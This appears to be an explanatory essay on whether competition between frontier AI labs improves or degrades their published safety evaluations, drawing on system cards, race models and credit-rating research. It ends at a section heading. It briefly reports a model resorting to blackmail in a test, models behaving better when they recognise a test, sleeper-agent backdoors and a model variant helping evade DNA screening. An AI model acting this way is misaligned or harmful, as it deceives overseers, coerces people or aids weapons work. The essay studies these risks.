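# Does commercial competition improve or degrade published safety evaluations of frontier AI?

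## What labs publish about the dangers of their models, and how to judge it

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do serious harm, and they publish an account of the tests around the time of release. Governments, customers and outside researchers depend on these accounts because few of them have the access or the money to repeat the tests. The labs are also commercial rivals, and people who follow the industry disagree about whether the rivalry makes the accounts better or worse.

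### The documents

The main document is the system card, which a lab issues with a model to describe its testing and safety. Some labs call it a model card or model report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, the model's honesty and obedience, and many ordinary capability benchmarks. (Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards, the looser one for vetted organisations.) OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and the company's internal use of the models.

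Google publishes this material in separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page describes the cards as simple, structured overviews, while Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks. Anyone who judged Google by the model card alone would miss the report, which is the more relevant of the two.

A risk report is a lab's published argument about the overall risk from its models, and it need not accompany a particular release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models as of mid-July. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions, consists of eight numbered claims followed by a list of ways they could be wrong. One is that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test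 may behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic redacted some information from the public version of the report.

Both kinds of document are based on a safety framework, a lab's own policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such policies by December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. The most common threats in these policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

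### One test, from threat to claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with harm of this kind. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses its own term for much the same procedure. Some evaluations are question sets that a computer can mark, and others are long tasks in which the model works with tools. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources such as web search.

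Anthropic's September 2026 card gives most of the steps behind its virology test. The threat comes from the company's safety framework, in which a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so labs choose tasks that stand in for parts of it. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Using a quiz already leaves out part of the threat, because it measures only some of the knowledge involved, and Anthropic itself describes weapons production as long, skilled work with many bottlenecks.

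Then the lab has to decide which version of the model to test. Labs save checkpoints during training (Anthropic calls them snapshots), and a checkpoint may differ from the model that customers receive. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test full of them, even if it could answer them. Anthropic therefore took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The passage that gives the VCT score does not identify the version tested. Anthropic writes in its summary of findings that all the evaluations "in this section" ran on the final snapshot, but it is unclear how much of the card "this section" covers.

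Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out the best a model can do. Weak elicitation lowers the score, which can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic had recently changed its version of the VCT to let newer models use their extended reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, but their order reversed under the new one, with scores of 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and for CB-1 it is probably right. But readers can see how much the ranking depends on the set-up only because the company published both pairs of scores.

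Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 is easier to interpret alongside the human baseline, the score that people reach on the same test. Experts averaged 0.221, so the model scored more than two and a half times as high. Labs have not always supplied this context. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three earlier reports, all of which included variants of the VCT, against the STREAM reporting standard. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the human baseline. The reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 included the baseline but left out confidence intervals, the margins of error around a score.

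The last step, from the scores to a claim about safety, is the hardest to check. Anthropic counts a VCT result as notable if it matches the expert average, which Mythos 5.1 and the two earlier models all easily exceeded. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.80. On a third test, which concerns evading DNA suppliers' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, which is below even the "low concern" level. However, Anthropic doubts that this test is a good proxy for real danger and intends to drop it.

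From this mixed evidence and its other tests, Anthropic concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. In the card's executive summary, the company judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the fuller findings it finds the matter difficult to settle with full confidence and treats the model as over the threshold to be cautious. A reader who stops at the summary sees only the firmest version. Here that version is also the most alarming, so the loss of nuance does not flatter the product, but another summary could easily leave out nuance in a way that does.

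The difficulty is greater for the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next card, agreed that the new model fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed its decision.

Selective reporting means publishing or framing results in a way that gives readers a different picture from the one the full evidence supports. It can happen at any of these steps, even when every sentence is true. Some gaps have other causes. Labs withhold some details of bioweapons tests because the information would help people who want to cause harm, and other details are missing because nobody thought to write them down.

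### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house, with contributions from outside evaluators. An outside evaluator is a private or government body, separate from the lab, that tests the lab's models or reviews its safety claims. An embedded evaluator does this work from inside the lab, with access close to an employee's.

SecureBio, which co-created the virology test, also does this kind of work. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It tested an early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, and that variant rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants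 with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published a summary on 2 December, about two weeks after customers got the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding such arrangements, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). But questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

### Five measures of quality

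"Better" and "worse" can mean several things when applied to a document of this kind. Five measures cover most of what critics and defenders of the labs argue about:

- Timeliness: whether the document is available when the model is, so that people can use it to decide something.
- Coverage: which threats, models and versions it deals with, and whether unwelcome results appear alongside the welcome ones.
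- Detail of method: whether a competent outsider could follow and criticise the test. This takes in the checkpoint, the elicitation, the margin of error and the human baseline.
- Soundness of the step from result to claim: whether the scores support the conclusion, and whether the lab had fixed in advance what result would have changed it.
- Independence: who ran the tests, who chose and paid those people, and who could delay or cut what they wrote.

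Improving a model card on one measure can make it worse on another. A card with little detail is easy to publish on time, while waiting for outside testers may make a card more independent but late. Timeliness can also be hard to check afterwards. Google DeepMind's index uses a single column for the date a card was added or last changed, so the index alone cannot show whether a card was published on time.

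*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides some systematic evidence on method and independence. It scored twenty evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports did tolerably on what the testers examined (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on the circumstances of the testing. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and only seven reports specified details such as the testers' level of access, computing power or time. Integrity, which covers how testers were chosen and paid, averaged 0.15. Only three reports had any information on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and it mostly concerned the people who supplied human baselines. Twelve reports described the testers' expertise to some extent, but only three described their background. None stated what later change to the model would make the results obsolete.

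The labs' commercial interests do not neatly explain these gaps. Seven of the twenty reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute), and all seven scored zero on integrity. The study is also limited by its coarse scale and by a sample that ends in February 2025, well before the current generation of documents.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, outsiders supplied the necessary settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second result to check it against. The collection includes mathematics and coding benchmarks,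 so these figures describe the field's reporting in general rather than its reporting on dangerous capabilities in particular.

None of the five measures shows how safe a model is, since a lab could document a dangerous model well or a harmless one poorly. Staufer and colleagues made this distinction in their scoring, where a report could earn full marks for review if it disclosed that there had been none and justified the lack. A card can even be more informative because it gives a worse verdict on the models, as Anthropic's September 2026 card does. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic cites greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and had already discussed the change in its August risk report.

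### What competition means, and why its effect is hard to isolate

Frontier labs compete for customers, investors, staff and release dates. The competition over customers and release dates is easy to see in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, two days after Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November and advertised faster output at a lower price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* came eight days later and also advertised lower costs. Launches this close together suggest pressure on release schedules, although we can't tell from the dates alone whether either company hurried because of the other.

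One view is that competition between labs degrades published safety evaluations, because careful testing takes time and bad results put off customers. The opposite view is that competition improves them, because labs compete for trust and face pressure to match what their rivals disclose. A third view is that other factors, especially law and the difficulty of measuring the risks, matter more than competition.

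It is hard to tell from the record which of the three views is right, because too much changed at once. The first company piloted a safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. Over the same period, rivalry sharpened, public attention grew, new regulation arrived, and models became far more capable, which gave labs more to report. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, and a European code of practice that requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. A system card that is longer in 2026 than in 2023 is consistent with all three views. There is also no frontier lab without competitors to serve as a comparison.

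Three of the ten evaluation experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed described a tension between companies' commercial pressure to deploy quickly and the timing of audits, including which version of the model testers see. This is testimony from a small group that the pressure exists, and it doesn't show how much the pressure changes what labs publish.

Narrower comparisons can help, such as between labs under the same law at the same time, or between documents from a single lab. Comparing documents from one lab already gives some reason for caution about attributing differences in scores to competition. In the same study, a long Google DeepMind technical paper on Gemini 1.5 received an average score of 1.44, while the company's short card for Gemma 2, a lightweight open model, received 0.56. Both documents were from December 2024, so the company faced the same rivals when it published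 them.

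## The case that competition degrades published evaluations

Some people argue that competition makes system cards and risk reports worse because a lab that writes them well gives up time, technical secrets and good publicity. They needn't think that anyone at the labs is dishonest, because ordinary commercial caution would be enough to make the documents less detailed.

### Days of lead

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that delaying a model for additional testing "risks losing market share to less-cautious competitors". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), named for the way organisations get used to breaking their own safety standards, describes an evaluation that might delay a release as "a potential impediment to competitive position" and adds that safety researchers'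 concerns may never reach the people who decide on deployment. Press reports of shortened testing at OpenAI fit this account.

The pressure can also lower quality without changing any dates. In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, Greenblatt argues that AI companies are often in such a rush to release a model that staff will finish anything blocking the release on time, even if its quality suffers. Requiring a lab to publish its safety findings before release could therefore produce a careless report. He would prefer reports every quarter, or within about a month of a release, partly because he thinks most of the danger comes from models that labs use internally, and a report published at release may come too late to cover that use. He accepts that any routine other than reporting at release may be too hard to establish.

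A lab might skip testing that would be worth doing for everyone else, as in this example with invented numbers. A lab has a model ready to release, and a rival is about to release a similar one. Another 30 days of testing would have a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $50 billion of harm. The lab would fix any flaw it found, so the expected benefit is $1 billion. The lab would bear a tenth of the harm through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The testing would cost $20 million. During the delay, the lab would lose $10 million of profit a day to the rival, and customers who would have preferred its model would lose $150 million of value in total.

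| Effect of 30 more days of testing (invented figures) | Lab | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | +$100m | +$1,000m |
| Staff and computing | −$20m | −$20m |
| Profit lost to the rival | −$300m | 0 |
| Customers' loss from waiting | 0 | −$150m |
| Total | −$220m | +$830m |

The lost profit determines the lab's decision, but it is not a net loss to society because the rival gains what the lab loses. If both labs waited 30 days, neither would lose customers to the other, and testing would leave each $80 million better off, ignoring postponed sales. The lab would also choose to test on its own if it bore more than 32% of the harm.

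The example depends on the tests being useful. If the chance of finding the flaw were 0.2% instead of 2%, the extra month would do society more harm than good, and the early release would be the right decision. The example also doesn't show that the published evaluation would get worse. A lab that skips the tests can say so in its system card, which would make the card less reassuring but no less honest. The card gets worse only if the lab also has some reason not to disclose that it skipped them.

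### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about speed mathematically. *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

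A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster when it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams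 and with their enmity. If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety, because skill matters so much that reducing safety gains too little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
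|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because teams can judge when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 1 or more gives complete safety. The most dangerous races in the model are therefore close ones between teams that know each other's capabilities, which is a fair description of frontier labs in autumn 2026.

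However, extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to about 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. At low levels of enmity and capability, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own, although it is always safest for them to know neither.

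Several of the model's assumptions fit frontier labs badly. The model has one race with one winner, whereas real labs sell rival AI models side by side and replace them within months. Nobody in the model sues a careless team, regulates it or refuses to buy from it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving all teams the same enmity and not modelling how they reach equilibrium. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero, which implies that it hurts them all equally. This assumption probably makes the model too optimistic about labs that can leave most of the damage to others, as in the invented example. Teams in the model cut corners even though they can't leave the damage to others.

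The model's biggest limitation for this question is that it doesn't include publication. The variable *s* represents precautions, and a lab could take few precautions and describe them fully. If the model applies to system cards at all, it implies that publishing detailed capability results could make the race more dangerous by showing competitors how close they are. But competitors can also learn from a card how much care a lab took, and the model has no stage at which a team sees that a rival is being careful and relaxes.

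Later work on races is no more settled. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the standard theory of investment, in which a firm facing a costly and irreversible mistake should usually wait. In its model, the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and the players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can lead to earlier deployment and less evaluation, but notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome, and that researchers need to establish the effect in each setting.

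Experts' opinions also differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts gave judgements and could revise them after reading one another's comments. One comment predicts that market forces will push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another says that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public and regulatory backlash.

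### What a full account gives away

Even a lab that tests its models well has commercial reasons to describe the testing vaguely. Bengio and colleagues report that commercial considerations often make it difficult for developers to share information about their risk assessments. For example, to show that it tried hard to elicit a model's capabilities, a lab would have to publish methods that a competitor could use to improve a product. Describing which checkpoints it tested and how they differed could also reveal something about how it trains its models.

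This pressure affects how much detail labs give about their methods more than it affects the other measures of quality. Labs already redact some material to keep secrets from rivals, and readers usually can't tell whether a gap protects a trade secret, withholds dangerous biological information or hides something embarrassing. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that secrecy about training data has legitimate purposes but can also conceal bad practice.

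A lab that keeps its methods secret from rivals could still show them in full to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the evaluator's opinion of them. Competition explains why a lab publishes few details, but it is a weaker excuse for refusing to show them to anybody.

### The penalty for candour

When a lab publishes a worrying result, journalists can write about it and legislators can cite it. A lab can avoid this by not running the test or not publishing the result. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 devoted about 30 pages to alignment and described a test in which the model resorted to blackmail. The blackmail drew a lot of attention, probably more than Anthropic expected. A rival could reasonably conclude that publishing so much about alignment is a publicity risk.

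Critics can make the problem worse. If they attack a shoddy system card more fiercely than a missing one, they punish the lab that published it and give other labs a reason to disclose nothing. One AI safety commentator, who wants outsiders to scrutinise cards much more closely, gave this warning in 2026 and said a shoddy card is better than none. The commentator proposes that reviewers also criticise the labs that stay silent. For example, if a company admits to an accident in training and argues poorly that it did no harm, a reviewer should explain the flaws in the argument and add that a named competitor has not revealed whether it had the same accident.

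That seems sensible, but reviewers would have to keep track of what each lab has left out, which is harder than criticizing what it published. It also works only if the silent lab minds the criticism, and a company whose customers never ask for a system card may not.

### Why the incentive could grow

The same commentator predicts that system cards will get worse by default, mainly because the temptation to mislead grows as models become more dangerous. While models pose little risk, a lab can truthfully report low risk and lose nothing. As the risk rises, a lab has to stretch the evidence further to keep reporting low risk. Governments also become more worried and more willing to intervene, so an honest report of high risk is more likely to lead to a forced slowdown. If labs believe the race is nearly over, they will see a slowdown as more damaging than ever.

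A lab in this position would have several audiences to reassure. Its own government might regulate it, foreign governments might respond with military threats, the public might protest, and employees might object. The commentator also thinks it plausible that, if a lab did build an AI that took over, most of its staff would sincerely have believed, on flimsy evidence, that this wouldn't happen. A misleading card can therefore come from people who have misled themselves, and outside criticism might help them as much as the public.

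Some of the forecast has little to do with labs' motives. Labs may have AI do more of the writing, and quality could dip while AI is only just good enough for the job. They may also run more of the tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the released model. Cards will rely more on private information as labs accumulate technical secrets, and outsiders will have less time to examine each card before the risks it describes could materialise. Competition contributes to the secrecy, but AI-written work could lower quality even at a lab with no rivals.

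The commentator concedes that other forces could improve published evaluations. AI could run more replications of each experiment and more ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see what changes, and could read more of the test transcripts. Labs may try much harder with their cards because more depends on them. Governments, outside groups and rival labs will also have more reason to check them. The commentator predicts that the forces degrading evaluations will outweigh these improvements, but doesn't estimate the size of either, so this is a judgement.

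The forecast is also hard to test. The obvious test would be to compare the risk that labs report with the real risk over time, but the labs' own documents are among the main sources of information about the real risk. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to raise its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" counts somewhat against the forecast, since the company reported bad news about itself while competing hard. But the change was small, and a "low" rating is unlikely to provoke the kind of government action that the argument is about. A lab that had to choose between "low" and "high" would be much more tempted to understate the risk.

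### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating is one of the few industries in which researchers have measured how competition affects published risk assessments. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade a company's bonds by how likely the company is to default, or fail to pay its debts. The company pays for the rating and wants a high grade, while investors read it for free and want an accurate one.

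Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare ratings under more and less competition between 1995 and 2006, controlling for overall differences between industries and between years.

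They found signs of lower quality. Ratings from the two older agencies were higher where Fitch was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation (14 percentage points) in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. With tighter controls, this fell to about one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Ratings were also less informative about the value of bonds. The link between ratings and bond yields, the returns that investors demand, was about a third weaker in industries with high competition than in those with low competition.

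Ratings predicted defaults much less well where Fitch had a larger share of the market. Where Fitch had about 13%, firms with speculative grades, the riskier half of the scale, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment grades. Where it had about 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These ratios don't control for the firms' finances, but with those controls the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two-thirds. The sample had fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

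Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had simply grown fastest where ratings were already rising or defaults were hard to predict. Fitch's share had no clear relation to demand for credit or to industry profits, and ordinary accounting data predicted defaults just as well where competition was high. Ratings also rose more for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

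Their preferred explanation is reputation. An agency accepts the cost of being accurate because a good reputation will bring it business later. If competitors are likely to take part of that business, its reputation is worth less and it has more reason to please today's customer. Slow feedback makes this worse, since some bonds mature ten or twenty years after their first rating. Feedback on a system card may be slower still. A lab that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe will usually look right for years, because the catastrophe is unlikely in any given year.

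Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, contradict the first of Becker and Milbourn's results. They also used Fitch's market share but controlled differently for unobserved features of industries, and found no relation between the share and the level of ratings. Evidence from outside the United States supports Becker and Milbourn. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) describes research linking the global agencies' greater market power to stricter ratings. In Japan, S&P's ratings rose relative to its ratings in other countries after a local competitor gained recognition from American regulators and weakened S&P's position.

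Even if Becker and Milbourn are right about bond ratings, their finding applies only loosely to AI labs. A rating agency judges other companies, and those companies can favour whichever agency treats them best. A frontier lab writing a system card judges its own product, so it has a conflict of interest however many rivals it faces. Rating agencies are more like outside evaluators who depend on labs for access or payment and might compete for that work by being easy to deal with. Ratings also use a single scale that investors can check against later defaults, while system cards have no such scale.

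Becker and Milbourn warn against applying their result to other markets. They cite research in which competition improved the work of equity analysts, whose short-term predictions investors can soon check and whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice. They also cite a study of insurance ratings in which a second agency's entry made the ratings more informative. On this evidence, the effect of competition on published risk assessments depends heavily on who pays for them and how soon anyone finds out they were wrong. In both respects, system cards look more like bond ratings than analysts' forecasts.

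## The case that competition improves published evaluations

Competition could also push labs to publish more. Most people who rely on a frontier model can't test it for dangers themselves, so they have to decide which lab to believe. If they favour labs that publish thorough evaluations, a lab that publishes little will lose customers, staff and goodwill to its rivals.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this might work. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested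 in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also expects other labs to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee AI better when labs share detailed risk analyses.

For published evaluations, the argument would go roughly like this. A lab runs a new kind of test and publishes the results. Some researchers choose to work there because of it, a bank asks its other AI suppliers for results from the same test, and a journalist asks a rival lab why it has none. The rival now has a reason to run the test and publish what it finds. The first lab then has to do more to stand out, such as describing its methods in more detail or letting outsiders check them.

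Recruits may be the most important audience for published evaluations. Many of them understand the tests, and some care about harm to people who will never be customers. Labs compete hard for them, so a lab could have good reason to write a careful system card even if no customer reads it. However, the evidence is mostly Amodei's testimony. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic's success makes the whole industry safer.

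Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough. He thinks the leading company has the most influence over the others, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the danger of commercial incentives, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators access to Anthropic, he called on governments to require the same of other labs, so he apparently didn't expect competition alone to make them follow.

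*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a sympathetic critique, argues that such a race can improve safety but is unlikely to bring every developer up to an adequate standard. It gives the example of Meta, which published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

Anthropic also gave way to competitive pressure in 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause dangerous development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet the company still commits to publishing. The current version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review. Publishing a report puts a lab at far less of a disadvantage than pausing does, so competition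 might improve labs' reporting on danger while weakening their response to it.

### Which customers care

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues that customers reward safety. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she told WIRED in December 2025 (*Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) to a carmaker's crash-test studies. A video of a dummy flying through a windscreen is alarming, but it can help sell the car if the maker has since improved the design. She thinks this makes the AI market partly self-regulating.

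Banks and health care companies are the clearest examples of such customers. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, Anthropic also hopes that its emphasis on security will win public sector customers. Ordinary consumers may care too. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, although those consumers were rewarding a political stand rather than the quality of a system card.

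Sales figures don't establish how much safety matters to customers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025 and OpenAI had 25%, but OpenAI disputes the figures. Kahn attributes Anthropic's success largely to better performance on tasks that businesses care about, especially coding. He adds that customers could become more sensitive to price as the gap between models narrows.

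Many businesses care about a narrower kind of safety than governments do. A bank wants a model that doesn't invent facts, leak company secrets or obey instructions hidden in a document. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model can't help a stranger make a virus, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the damage. A lab competing for the bank's business therefore has good reason to report on reliability and security, but less reason to report on catastrophic risks. The two kinds of safety sometimes overlap. Anthropic's *Safety and Security info sheet* presents its research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase sets off hidden instructions, as a warning about data breaches and sabotage in businesses.

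Even customers who want a safe product may not want to hear about danger. Airlines learned to keep safety out of their advertising (Fortune, 2026). The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Airlines moved safety information into legally required briefings. If AI customers react like air passengers, a lab could lose business by being the first to discuss a danger.

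### Why buyers distrust silence

Economists have a more general reason to expect companies to disclose how good their products are. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, buyers treat silence as bad news, so sellers voluntarily reveal their products' quality. They proved this for a single seller, and Boyan Jovanovic extended it to any number of sellers in 1982.

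Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect 50 and pay 50. A firm of quality 80 could get 80 by proving its quality, so it would disclose, and so would every other firm above 50. The firms still silent would then average 25, so buyers would pay them only 25, and those above 25 would disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every firm has disclosed, except perhaps one of quality 0, which has nothing to gain by disclosing.

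If disclosure costs money, unravelling stops early. Suppose disclosure costs *c* and every firm below some quality *t* stays silent. Buyers pay a silent firm the average of that group, *t*/2. A firm of quality exactly *t* gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't. It must be indifferent between the two, so *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosing | Firms that stay silent | Price of a silent firm | Share of firms that disclose |
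|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None above 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | Below 20 | 10 | 80% |
| 30 | Below 60 | 30 | 40% |
| 50 | Below 100 | 50 | 0% |

When disclosure is expensive, buyers can't infer much about a firm's quality from its silence. If disclosing costs 30, a firm of quality 55 would have 25 left after disclosing, so it does better to stay silent and receive 30. Buyers can't distinguish it from a firm of quality 5. Similarly, a lab that publishes little might have a dangerous model, or it might have a fairly safe model and secrets to protect.

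The advantages and drawbacks of disclosure can differ for each item in a system card, so a lab could publish a test score without describing the elicitation methods used to get it.

### How rivals change the calculation

Competition can make disclosure more damaging to a lab because rivals learn from what it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. The commercial sensitivity exists mostly because Anthropic has competitors, whereas misuse would be a danger regardless.

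METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it cut might help rival developers move faster. This is probably an extreme case, because few subjects would interest a competitor more. A virology score, for example, would reveal much less about how to build a better model.

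In the worked example, if new rivals raised the cost of disclosure from 10 to 30, the share of firms that stay silent would rise from 20% to 60%. But rivalry could increase the reward for disclosure too, since buyers with several suppliers can more easily switch to the one they trust. Suppose each point of expected quality now adds *k* to the price instead of 1. A firm of quality *t* is then indifferent when *kt* − *c* = *kt*/2, so firms below 2*c*/*k* stay silent. If the cost rises to 30 and *k* rises to 3, the cut-off is still 20. If *k* rises to 6, the cut-off falls to 10 and more firms disclose than before.

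The same model can therefore support either view of competition, though in its simplest form it supports neither, because a firm's decision to disclose doesn't depend on how many competitors it has. Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, notes that this surprising result relies on many strong assumptions, and describes several ways competition could matter. One of them favours the race to the top. If two silent firms look identical to buyers, they can compete only on price, and their profits may disappear. At least one then has a reason to offer higher quality and prove it, but the other may still do best by staying silent and charging a low price.

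### Do the theorem's conditions hold for AI?

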